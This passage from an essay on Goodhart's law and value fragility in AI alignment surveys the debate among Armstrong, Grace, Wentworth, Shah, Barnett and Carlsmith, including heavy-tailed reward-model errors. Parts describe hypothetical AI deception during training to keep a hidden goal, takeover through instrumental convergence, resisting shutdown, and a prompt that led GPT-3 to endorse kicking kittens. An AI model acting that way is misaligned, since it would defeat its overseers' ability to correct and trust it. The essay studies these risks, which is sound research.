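His algebra is correct, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about how people choose proxies. Another commenter clarified that complaint with an example from target shooting. Suppose T is a score that drops one point for each inch a shot lands from the bullseye, and the shooter's sights are off by an inch to the right. Let P measure closeness to the point where the sights are aimed, scaled to match T for shots that land left of the bullseye. Between the bullseye and the aim point, T falls from 0 to −1, P rises from 0 to 1, and M rises from 0 to 3. M is highest exactly where the shooter happened to aim. M is a possible target, but the shooter would have had to draw it after firing. Someone who had wanted M from the beginning would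 probably have missed it too, in some other way.

This commenter thought that disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, not from a near miss. A shooter forgets a dimension, for example, if the aim is good but the bullet never stops at the target's distance.

A deeper version of the complaint concerns the symmetry that Armstrong assumed in 2019. Under that assumption, the AI's estimate of T is centered on P even in states nobody has seen. If P can reach 1,000, the AI expects T to be about 1,000 as well, with equal chances of more or less. Someone could instead hold that past agreement between T and P is almost no evidence about such states, and expect T there to be close to its ordinary average, say zero. The average W is then −1,000, and people should expect a decline without knowing anything special about human values. Those who blame optimization itself start from roughly this second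 assumption. Armstrong's argument shows that there is no reason to fear the proxy if ignorance is symmetric, but it doesn't justify assuming that symmetry.

Other commenters objected that M is harder to define than T. If T is human flourishing and P is gross domestic product, then M is twice GDP minus human flourishing. Defining M therefore requires defining flourishing, and anyone who could do that could maximize flourishing directly.

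Armstrong answered that M is only slightly harder to define, because P is easy to define by assumption. He concluded that complexity can't explain why everyone expects a Goodhart problem rather than a reverse one. The use of a proxy can't explain it either, since both goals have the same proxy. The expectation must come from something specific that people know about human values.

A slight difference in complexity can matter a lot to an AI that favors simple hypotheses. Suppose it halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description. If adding P to the description takes 20 bits, M starts out about a million times less probable than T. This gives the AI a reason to expect T rather than M, but only because T has the shorter description. If a being's goal had a short description and happened to equal 2P − T, the AI would penalize T instead. So the objection weakens the symmetry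 argument but doesn't show that every goal is vulnerable.

One commenter defended Goodhart's law on empirical grounds. The commenter said that people have seen many measures diverge from goals in bad ways and none in good ways, and that this pattern would be very unlikely without some mechanism causing it. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as measures that nobody gains much by gaming. For example, people rarely try to game their age to get a senior discount. The evidence may be less one-sided than it looks, since people have more reason to investigate a measure that ruined something than one that worked better than expected.

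Armstrong agrees that the pattern needs explaining. He suggests that it might come from the simple variables people use to describe the world, such as separate amounts of friendship and fun. He expects that value fragility and Goodhart effects would both be much weaker if people used variables close to the minimum of those amounts. In his toy model with a hundred components, a proxy that tracks the smallest component can't rise unless all the components at the bottom rise, though the designers would still need to know all hundred components.

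### What an AI can do with one inequality

Even if Armstrong is right that the fear of a proxy contains information about T, that information may not be enough to act on. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* pointed out that the inequality compares W under only two policies, the default and π*. If W can be any function, we can infer little from those two values about its value under other policies. The AI would then find a very different policy that also scores high on P in "some very Goodharty way", and the inequality would be no evidence against it.

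Suppose the errors under different policies in the nail factory are independent. When the AI learns that making 1,000 pieces would be a disaster, it learns nothing about making 999. It still expects T to be 999 if it makes 999 pieces, so it makes 999.

Armstrong had dealt with a similar difficulty earlier that year in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. The "closest unblocked strategy" problem occurs when designers forbid one bad plan and the system switches to the closest one they haven't forbidden.

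The commenter suggested adding the assumption that the default also beats every policy that does "too well" on P, but suspected this might just be a complicated way of describing a satisficer, an agent that stops once its score is good enough. Someone would also have to set the threshold for "too well". The reply in the thread was that one can't infer too much from a single bit of information. Armstrong had already said in the post that the AI would need information beyond the inequality to find a good W.

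The objection is weaker if similar policies have similar errors, as one would expect in a factory. A warning about making 1,000 pieces would then also count against making 999, and perhaps against making 800. How far the warning extends depends on how the AI thinks the errors are related, which it can't infer from the inequality.

Another commenter asked how an AI that knows only P could assign probabilities to W. The designers could calculate the correction W′ for it, but they would have to do so again whenever the AI became more capable, which seems risky if it can modify itself. The same commenter devised the example behind the 20-hour school week, and used it to argue that an AI wouldn't know when to stop even if it knew that exactly one feature was missing, that T was a weighted sum and that the total was limited.

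A third commenter doubted that anyone could calculate W even in principle. T might be one person's sense of beauty, which others can learn about only by asking that person to judge a limited number of things, and those judgments are only a measurement of T. Armstrong replied that knowing a measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances is still much better than nothing, and that people probably know quite a bit more than that.

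He gives a more ambitious version of this answer in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, which considers 1,005 variables that humans might care about and argues that ordinary expected-utility maximization can work fine if it takes all of the AI's uncertainty and knowledge into account. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to his work on this approach, disagrees. It also withdraws its writer's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least overcomes the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, where P is T plus noise.

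In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepts that the problem will always remain if some of the key variables are missing, and he quotes Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables going to extreme values. An AI can hedge between the 1,005 things on its list, but it can't assign a probability to something that isn't there, so Armstrong's remedy protects only the features that the AI already suspects might matter. He could still be right about the cause of the harm, since a person who didn't care about the missing variable would lose nothing.

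## The view that the harm comes from optimization itself

The commenter who disputed Armstrong's remark in 2019 thought almost any agent, human or not, would have trouble with its proxies. An agent develops a proxy in surroundings where P predicts T. Aggressive optimization usually changes those surroundings a great deal, and eventually the assumptions behind the proxy stop holding. After that, increasing P affects T much as random action would, so the agent might as well do nothing and save the resources. None of these steps involves friendship, novelty or anything else that people in particular care about.

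At least four mechanisms could support this view, and they don't all have the same result. The correlation between a proxy and what is valued may not hold under new conditions. A world that already suits an agent may be easier to spoil than to improve. Features may compete for resources. And a powerful system with other goals may take those resources from everyone else.

### Correlations outside familiar conditions

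The first mechanism is the extremal argument that Carlsmith reconstructed. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* explained why the correlation between the proxy and T should break down. Two quantities are generally uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated, and a correlation in familiar conditions is not by itself a good reason to expect one far outside them. So by default the correlation breaks down there, and T "regresses back down to its mean".

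The default gives way wherever there is a good reason, as the commenter's examples show.

| P | T | Reason to expect the link to last |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | Human flourishing | None beyond the past correlation |
| GDP | Logarithm of GDP | T rises whenever P does, by definition |
| Mass of an object | Number of protons and neutrons in it | Basic physics, over a very wide range |
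| Well-being of the worst-off person | Average well-being | The average can't be below the minimum |

The commenter expects a Goodhart effect for the first pair, in which maximizing GDP hard enough makes flourishing stop rising and then fall. The second pair is safe, and so is Armstrong's mirrored goal, which contains P. In the third, an optimizer could make an object enormously heavy while the correlation still held, but it would eventually create a black hole and break the correlation. The last pair needs a closer look.

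This mechanism returns T to its average, which is a decline only if T started above average. That average depends on the options the optimizer searches. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, the optimizer searches all possible arrangements of matter, and the average T is close to zero. If it only chooses among essays by a language model, the average T is that of an ordinary essay.

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, describes another case where the default fails. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that if something like a convex loss function represents a person's values, a small change in its parameters moves the optimum only slightly. (Putting a minus sign in front of the whole function is also a small change to the specification, and it produces the worst possible outcome.)

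*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more pessimistic formal result, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing expected P will cause a catastrophe unless its designers put an astronomical number of bits into specifying P. But the paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, that under certain conditions even a proxy with little information about T can improve on the present if the designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough. In both results, the danger comes from combining a poor specification with great capability.

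### A world that is already good

The next step in the 2019 commenter's argument was that when agents have been working to raise T, random changes to the world are more likely to lower it than to raise it. The commenter first explained this in terms of entropy, or disorder, but then decided that entropy was only a rough stand-in for the real reason, which was that T was already unusually high compared with what one would expect from the universe.

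For example, suppose that changes made without regard to T are equally likely to leave it at any value from 0 to 100. If T starts at 90, it falls nine times out of ten and loses 40 points on average. If it starts at 10, it rises nine times out of ten and gains 40 points on average. Through this mechanism, the same optimizer makes things worse on average for agents who are well off and better for those who are badly off.

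In another forum discussion, a commenter used symmetry to make a similar point. Suppose an AI makes as many paperclips as it can. This should be as likely to raise the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses as to lower it. If paperclip production generally lowered any quantity that nobody was optimizing, it would also have to lower the negative of that quantity, which is impossible. But the number of happy people will probably fall, because people have already arranged much of the world to keep it high.

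The 2019 commenter concluded that a decline, unlike a shortfall, depends on the agent's relationship with the universe. They still thought declines were common, but allowed for exceptions such as an agent that wants to maximize entropy.

### Competition for resources

A system can also harm T without doing anything random. In the same commenter's example of the 20-hour school week, P = *x* and T = *x* + 2*y*, starting from *x* = 2 and *y* = 10. T rose from 22 to 30 while *x* filled idle hours, then fell to 20 as *x* took hours from *y*.

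The commenter added that *y* had always been 10 in the past, while *x* had varied between 1 and 4. All the past data therefore fit T = P + 20 exactly, so P correlated perfectly with T and nobody could have learned from them that *y* mattered.

The result depends on how much *y* is worth. If T = *x* + *wy*, it starts at 2 + 10*w* and always ends at 20:

- If *w* is at most 1, maximizing P is the best policy and there is no shortfall.
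- If *w* is between 1 and 1.8, T falls during the last stretch but still ends above its starting value.
- If *w* is above 1.8, T declines.

If no resources are idle at the start, any *w* above 1 produces a decline. Competition for resources therefore guarantees a shortfall when the omitted feature is worth more per unit, but it guarantees a decline only when that feature is worth enough more or resources are already tight. A general theorem extends this reasoning to many competing features, under its own assumptions.

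### A powerful system with other goals

Another participant in the 2019 discussion thought the explanation was simpler. The system has one goal and people have others, and the system pursues its goal best by taking power away from people. Writers on AI risk call this *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as energy, money and control.

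This participant imagined people who care only about seeing red, to show that the harm has little to do with complicated values. Every second, T gains one point for each cone cell in a human eye that detects red. Red light is scarce, so T is low. People pursuing this goal themselves would presumably work out what they wanted and find it. But if they build a machine to make sure they can see red forever, they have to specify both the reward and which things in the world are people. That has no short description. If they make a single mistake, a machine that maximizes hard might show red to itself.

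People then have a huge shortfall, because the machine controls the resources that could have given them all the red they wanted, but only a small decline, because they saw little red to begin with. In general, this mechanism makes T harder for everyone else to attain. Whether T also falls from its present level depends on how good things were before.

The argument is strong when a system always has a use for more resources and can take them, but weaker when the system's goal is easy to satisfy or people can still outcompete it.

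### When errors have heavy tails

All four mechanisms leave open how quickly T falls as optimization gets stronger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked this out for a simple model in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In the model, P = T + N, where the error N is the amount by which the proxy overrates an option. (N is Armstrong's W with the sign reversed.) T and N are independent. The optimizer picks at random among the options with P above some threshold *t*, and stronger optimization means a higher *t*.

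The result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−*ax*). Financial returns are heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed because values far from the average are extremely rare.

If T and N are both normal with an average of zero and the same spread, the likeliest way to get a very high P is for both to be fairly high. Options with a P of 10 have an average T of 5. If N is heavy-tailed and T has a sufficiently lighter tail, the likeliest way is an ordinary T and one enormous error. A higher threshold then selects for larger errors, and T goes back to its baseline:

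E[T | P ≥ *t*] → E[T] as *t* → ∞

The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart. But if the probability of an error falls faster than any exponential as the error gets larger, and T has no upper limit, the average T of the selected options also grows without limit.

When the researchers first posted the result online, a reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since being no better off than without optimization isn't very bad. One of the researchers replied that the name alluded to "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. They added that the baseline might be terrible if it meant a superintelligent system putting the world in a random state. But within the model, independence ensures that selecting for high P never leaves the average T below that of an unselected option.

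Kwa and colleagues also prove a version for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and its score serves as P. Training rewards the chatbot for a high P and penalizes it for departing from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot in conditions where P is accurate.

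With heavy-tailed rewards, the chatbot can raise P while barely departing from its original behavior. Suppose it produces outputs scoring above *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. Each of those outputs scores at least *t*, so average P rises by about 10 or more. If an original output exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, the divergence is about 0.15 when *t* is a thousand and 0.0003 when *t* is a million. If the original probability is e^(−*t*) instead, the divergence stays near 10. Any larger number could replace the 10, so in the heavy-tailed case P can rise without limit while the chatbot behaves almost exactly as it did before, and a light-tailed T stays at its baseline.

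This proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both keep growing, which could let T rise. They also tested two open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. These results suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and later reward models may differ.

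These theorems don't require T to be a human value. If T were what a beaver wants from a dam, the same tails in N would cause the same trouble. But the tail of T does matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the case where T and N both follow power laws, which are heavy-tailed. If T has the heavier tail, the correlation between P and T among the top options approaches 1. An investor who makes most of their money from a few enormous successes could therefore select very hard on an imperfect measure.

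If T can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, average T first rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply and returns to its unselected level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the decline a "strong" Goodhart's law, although it is harmful only compared with stopping earlier. They suggest that with such errors, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even when the correlation between P and T is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

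### Errors that depend on T

Independence is the least plausible assumption in the model. A reader of the original posts gave the example of smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. The error there comes from the kind of world the optimizer has made, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

Dependence between T and N doesn't always matter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if T and N are jointly normal and T varies more than N, then T keeps rising as selection gets stronger, even if the two are correlated. At the same time, the correlation between P and T within the selected group shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". It is also a reason for caution about the first mechanism, because a correlation can vanish among the top options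 without T falling back to its average.

With other kinds of dependence, T can stop rising even though the errors are light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, T is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when T is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so P is right on average for every value of T. But an error of 10 is five standard deviations from the mean, while a T of 10 is ten and so far rarer. Nearly all the options with a very high P therefore have a T of at most 1 and a large positive error, and stronger selection eventually stops helping. Kwa and colleagues say that the average T of the selected options goes back to zero, but it actually approaches 1, because options with a T close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high P.

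Dependence can also cause a real decline in T. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, T is never negative and averages 1, and options with a low T tend to have larger errors. For one choice of parameters, options with P above 100 have an average T of about 0.0001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which T falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of T. The worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so very strong selection picks them out. A human rater could produce a similar pattern by judging most plans well but occasionally being wildly wrong about terrible ones.

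El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users could generate such errors. In a simple simulation, they chose among 100,000 content recommenders using a measure that underestimated how much users get hooked on what they have already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the recommender that scored highest on it scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best recommender. They don't consider this result compelling evidence about real systems.

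A practical check would need to look at P and T together. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes one for systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest P. The check estimates how T varies with an answer's rank on P. Unlike methods that look only at the tail of P, it requires a set of answers whose T is already known.

### What the argument still assumes about values

Armstrong's side can reply that several of these mechanisms depend on what the agent values. The second mechanism works only if the world scores unusually well on T. An agent that is badly off, or a newcomer whose tastes nobody has catered to, may gain from the same disruption. The third works only if T gives enough weight to a feature that P omits. In the example, *w* must be above 1.8, and optimization itself does not determine *w*.

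The first mechanism also depends on such assumptions. Armstrong replied to one commenter that if T equals the largest of a collection of variables, it is in practice positively correlated with most proxies that are simple to express in those variables. Suppose someone needs only one of a hundred projects to succeed spectacularly. A system that pushes any single project far enough will satisfy them, even if it ruins the other ninety-nine. If they needed all hundred to succeed, ruining even one would be a failure.

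The fourth mechanism depends least on what people value, as the example of the people who love red shows. But it generally guarantees only that maximizing P yields less T than maximizing T would, which Armstrong never disputed.

Still, these conditions aren't specific to humans. Any agent that has long arranged its surroundings to suit itself, and that wants several things that require the same resources, will tend to meet them, as a beaver probably does. Armstrong was right that utility functions in general don't have to meet them, but his reference to what humans typically care about seems too narrow.

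## The view that learned values will be close enough

Yudkowsky's examples and Armstrong's toy models mostly involve an objective that somebody wrote down and got wrong. Engineers can instead train a model to learn what people want from examples, as they do with reward models that predict human ratings. Some researchers think a learned objective would have much smaller errors than a written one, so people would lose little.

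### Forgetting the nostrils

Katja Grace made this case in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). In the usual illustrations of fragility, she says, someone tries to define a good future and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils, which is easy to do when making a list. A model trained on many photographs of faces may draw an odd ear or a wrong shadow, but it draws nostrils, because nearly every face it learned from had them. Grace says such a model's imperfect idea of a face would usually meet her standards for "very facelike". She expects a model that learns what human flourishing looks like in many scenarios to do similarly well.

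She also suspects that people underrate written descriptions. The standard examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining how a careless person might slip up, and a hundred people working for a hundred years might get quite close. She doesn't claim that either method would capture human values exactly. But she doubts that any error at all loses everything, and thinks people might recognize a somewhat misaligned AI's future as a "wondrous utopia", just not the best one imaginable. In other words, there could be a shortfall without a decline. (She also questions whether an AI would take over suddenly, before anyone could correct it.)

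Grace doesn't have to deny that some features are indispensable. Her argument is that a learned P is unlikely to miss one.

Evidence about values does differ from photographs of faces in one way, because a model can reproduce nostrils without representing whether they matter, but a model that scores possible futures has to predict what happens to T when something familiar disappears. In the example of the 20-hour school week, *y* had always been 10, so past data couldn't show that it mattered. Similarly, data on human behavior can't show that consciousness matters, because everyone in the data is conscious. Human writing helps because people write about things that have never happened, including unconscious robots and days that repeat forever.

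Grace's view holds only if the learned objective is close to T and stays close in unfamiliar conditions, and the system acts on it.

### What counts as close

In the top-rated comment on Grace's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that "distance" between value systems has no agreed meaning. Two systems that look similar to a person may be far apart in the terms a neural network uses to represent the world, and systems that look different may be close. He allowed that value may not be very fragile when people judge the distance, but said that it is fragile under many mathematically simple measures and that nobody knows how to write down the measure people use.

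The flipped minus sign in *Formalizing the fragility of values* shows what he means. If distance is the number of changed characters, T and −T are only one character apart, though few people would call them similar.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning distance measures. Simple rules for recognizing images or speech would be fragile too, yet learned models handle both tasks well. Shah then raised two objections to his own reply.

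One was adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. Shah thought image collections were too poor to teach a model human concepts, so it learned other concepts that predicted the labels equally well. In his view, a model that could also touch and hear things, and act on the world and see what happened, would learn concepts more like people's. He didn't claim that the same data would teach it values, partly because it isn't clear what people value.

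The other objection was that many objectives fit the same observed behavior, so a model might learn, for example, to seek influence instead of what its designers wanted. Shah considered this a real worry but only loosely related to fragility. The connection seems closer than that if the question is whether learned values will be close enough, since an objective can fit all the data and still be far from T.

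Wentworth thought Shah had conceded the main point about images. A model can predict well and still group things differently from people. If it treats two plans as nearly the same when a person would find one wonderful and the other terrible, its accuracy elsewhere doesn't help. More data might fix this, but he doubted that people could reliably tell whether it had.

Shah predicted that models would become good at captioning images, which they have. He also predicted that vision models with richer data would have roughly the same concept of a tree as people, though they might not know about Christmas trees. Wentworth accepted the second prediction but didn't expect it to carry over to values, which depend partly on what people would choose in situations that never arise. A model needs something like the concept of a tree to predict the physical world, but in his view it could do so without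 the idea that anything has goals. People also agree much more about trees than about values.

Some of this looks weaker now that models learn from human writing, because it is hard to predict what a novelist or an angry customer will write next without keeping track of what they want. The point about disagreement still holds, because a model can't match everyone's values if those values conflict.

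Shah and Wentworth were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, whereas Wentworth wanted something people could check. Wentworth compared AI safety to designing the world's largest bridge, where no responsible engineer would proceed just because earlier bridges had stayed up. Another commenter answered that verification is only a means to making things go well. Both positions are reasonable, and someone could think the errors will probably be small while refusing to stake everything on that.

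*Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, which appeared about a year later, argued that the discussion had left out how an objective leads to an outcome. It treats fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome gets if the motives of the key actors change slightly, given everything else about the situation. Two people who agree on how far P is from T could still disagree about fragility if one imagines a single AI that maximizes P without restraint and the other imagines many limited AI services with incentives to behave.

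Wentworth replied that the two parts can be studied separately. For a given error in P, one can find the reachable state of the world that maximizes P and check whether its T is close to the best available. Each scenario determines which states are reachable and which errors are likely. In a sudden takeover, the AI's own concepts would probably determine which outcomes count as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, outcomes might count as similar if they are about equally profitable. The reviewer liked this formulation but wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

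### Close on average and close everywhere

One meaning of "close" does give a guarantee, as with the small bounded error in Armstrong's toy model. If P is never more than ε away from T in any state, and *p* and *b* are again the states that maximize P and T, then:

T(*p*) ≥ P(*p*) − ε ≥ P(*b*) − ε ≥ T(*b*) − 2ε

The shortfall is therefore at most 2ε, however strong the optimizer is. The reviewer cites a version of this bound for an agent that collects rewards over time, where the loss is at most 2ε per step.

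Training on examples can show that errors are small on average over situations like those in the data, but it doesn't usually establish closeness of this kind. Suppose T runs from 0 to 100, and a learned P is within 1 point of it for all but one plan in a million, which P overrates by 1,000 points. Those mistakes add a thousandth of a point to the average error, and someone choosing among ten plans almost certainly won't encounter one. An optimizer that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand overrated ones, and it will choose one of them, because they all score at least 1,000 and no other plan can score more than 101.

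A commenter on Grace's post suggested a way to test whether learned concepts survive this kind of search. Adversarial examples might be so rare that only someone trying to fool the model would find them, in which case an AI pursuing its own idea of the good could be safe. The commenter proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like. If that image looks like a cat, the world that an AI scores as best might be pretty good too. But the commenter then quoted research suggesting that the image wouldn't look like a cat, because optimizing an image to make a network's neurons fire as strongly as possible tends to produce noise and meaningless fine patterns.

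This is evidence against maximizing a learned score without restraint, but weaker evidence against other uses of a learned concept. An image generator asked for the most cat-like cat will usually produce an ordinary cat, because it produces a likely picture for the request and doesn't search all possible images for the highest score. Another commenter argued that P could be very sensitive to small errors and still be safe to use if the AI optimizes mildly, while a hard maximizer could cause trouble even with a fairly robust P.

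Shah accepted part of the objection. If developers froze an AI's picture of human values and then kept making the AI more capable, he thought it was "reasonably likely to go badly". He expected the AI to go on learning about values as it became more capable. He also pointed out that Wentworth presumably didn't share his values exactly, yet making Wentworth more capable wouldn't obviously doom him. (It wouldn't obviously not doom him either, he added.)

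The hope that an AI will keep learning depends on its picture of values improving at least as fast as its ability to find flaws in that picture, and on the AI wanting the corrections.

### Language models and ordinary morality

Matthew Barnett updated the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). His evidence was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, which usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of taking their words literally.

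Barnett thinks people who debate whether AIs understand values or care about them have neglected a third possibility, a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. An AI that merely understood values might lie when asked about them, or not answer. GPT-4 did answer, and Barnett says it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones with "fidelity approaching an average human", at least in text. He expected people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as a value function about as good as human judgment.

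Barnett argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once expected this step to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares retold the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like this. He concludes that the institute's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they once did, and that complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values instead of having programmers write them out.

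Yudkowsky gives the standard reply, that understanding a value is not the same as wanting it. Soares remembers people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and figure out human values, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett accepts the distinction and says that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about maximizing human value. But he thinks the institute's researchers expected it to be difficult both to specify the function and to make an AI care about it, so progress on specifying it should carry some weight.

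GPT-4's ability to judge what people value should count for something, but perhaps not for much. Engineers could connect its judgments to a separate system that maximizes them, so GPT-4 wouldn't need to care about those values. But that system would in effect search for plans that GPT-4 overrates, and such plans are sometimes easy to find. One forum user told GPT-3, an older model, that kicking kittens was virtuous and asked whether to kick two or four. It concluded that more was better. Later models may resist that trick, but an optimizer would try far more wordings than any user.

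Barnett and his critics also sometimes mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly the judgments people give when asked. Yudkowsky has often been more interested in what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Barnett treats that as an ideal rather than the minimum needed to avoid extinction. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says he uses "alignment" for the much more modest goal of an AI that doesn't kill practically everyone.

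Ordinary judgments are a reasonable standard for an AI that drives people to hospital or runs a warehouse, but they give less guidance to one that will decide what happens to distant galaxies. A commenter on Grace's post called this problem "ignorance of values" and said that people don't know what they value in unfamiliar situations, so designers can't specify it and an AI may have nothing definite to learn. One could teach the AI how people prefer to reflect on their values, but the commenter thought deciding which kinds of reflection to trust was itself a hard philosophical project.

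Another commenter asked whether an AI that had learned from human behavior would treat creating extra happy people as good or neutral, a question on which philosophers disagree. Human behavior doesn't settle it, so the designers would have to add assumptions about which behavior reflects people's values and which is a mistake. Many people might regard the resulting decision as catastrophic.

Grace's example of nostrils doesn't help with this problem, since there is no large collection of correct answers to learn from. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that it is important for AIs to do philosophy in a human-like way. This fits the concern about ignorance, because an AI that reflects very differently from people might start with their ordinary judgments and reach conclusions they would reject.

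### Whether the system will care

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes the bolder claim that GPT-4's good behavior probably generalizes, much as one would expect of a person. He finds this simple explanation more plausible than the possibilities that GPT-4 is lying about its motives or predicts human morality without caring about it. He doesn't think this proves that AIs smarter than people will be easy to align. He also relies on the argument that judging work is usually easier than doing it, which would help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

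An AI that cares about people and one that only predicts what they want to hear may behave identically in familiar conditions. We can therefore use GPT-4's conduct to rule out many bad motives, but not to tell those two apart. Barnett has to rely on a judgment about which explanation is simpler. This is legitimate, but others find different explanations simple. Some critics suspect that a language model's only real aim is to predict text accurately, which requires it to understand values but not to adopt them.

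Deception is a more serious problem for Grace's argument. A commenter on her post accepted that a learned objective might be only slightly wrong if training kept pushing it towards the intended one. But if an AI with some other goal realizes that behaving well is the best way to get through training unchanged, it will behave well whatever that goal is, and training will no longer push the goal towards the intended one. The goal, the commenter wrote, "could be totally off, not just slightly wrong". The commenter also warned that an AI could become deceptive after deployment.

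The face analogy does not cover a system that behaves well only while someone is checking, because a model that draws faces has no reason to do so. Grace's argument is about how accurately a system learns, and it leaves open whether the system's own goals are the ones its training was meant to produce.

### A broad target

The *robust values hypothesis*, which people have discussed on AI safety forums, tries to state more precisely what would have to be true for approximate values to be good enough. It assumes that some core of human values contains most of what matters, such as whatever benevolent people have in common. It then makes three claims:

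- There is a large region of value systems around this core, and any of them would be an acceptable thing for an AI to optimize.
- The core is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learning systems would arrive at because it is useful for describing the world.
- Optimizing a value system in the region is safe, in the sense that it doesn't destroy humanity's future. A stronger version says that people would be happy with the result if they understood it fully.

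Each claim comes in degrees. The region can be larger or smaller, learning systems can find the core more or less easily, and the values can withstand more or less optimization.

The claims are also largely independent. A complicated and fragile concept could still be easy to learn. A capable AI might learn exactly which tools it takes to build microscopic machines, for instance, even though one wrong detail would make them useless. So even if AIs reliably learned human values, small errors might still be fatal. It could also be that a wide range of values is acceptable but training almost never reaches it.

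Some people who like the idea of natural abstractions doubt that human values are one. They think "do what I mean" or "accept correction" is a simpler target that an AI is more likely to find. Shah made a similar point in an exchange with Wentworth. He wanted AIs that try to help, as a personal assistant does without a full account of the employer's values, rather than AIs that guess people's values and then optimize them. Wentworth replied that this still requires concepts like wanting and agency, which nobody has defined well enough to check.

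Others argue that if an AI wants to do whatever people want but isn't sure what that is, it has a reason to study them, and its understanding of their values should improve. Its first guess would have to be good enough for it to avoid doing serious damage in the meantime and to understand that people want it to be honest and to let them switch it off. Language models might supply that guess. On this view, the AI's initial understanding of people's values can contain larger errors, but it still has to want to learn those values.

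Nobody has established how large the region is. Critics also worry that if an approach seems to work but doesn't, it could persuade developers to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

### Whether safe AIs have to be like humans

Carlsmith defends a different kind of closeness in a November 2025 essay. He recommends building AIs that follow instructions, and claims that AIs with alien motives can still do this safely "on the inputs that matter".

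Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs' motives will turn out to be quite strange, but he doesn't take it for granted that they will be alien. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which favored people who left descendants but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith notes that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made it their goal. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in their development, so those concepts are available when later training shapes their motives.

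Carlsmith compares AIs to image classifiers to explain why strangeness might be tolerable. Some classifiers make mistakes no person would make when pictures are altered, so they clearly don't see as people do. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those they learned from. For safety, Carlsmith says, an AI has to behave well when it has a real opportunity to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power, but odd behavior in other situations may not matter.

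He would like AIs to treat such actions as a very honest person treats lying. An honest person checks whether what they are about to say is a lie, and if it is, they don't say it. They wouldn't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, even though that would mean fewer lies in total. This matters for fragility because an AI with a slightly unusual idea of what counts as a lie will get some borderline cases wrong, whereas a maximizer with a slightly wrong idea of value has an incentive to look for the cases where the error is largest.

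Carlsmith also argues that an AI can want some power and still not try to take over, because it has to weigh that desire against its objections to the available methods and the consequences of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a little ambition would be enough to motivate one. That may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with less capable AIs that could help researchers make the next generation safe. Developers can also limit such an AI's opportunities to take over, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on its motives.

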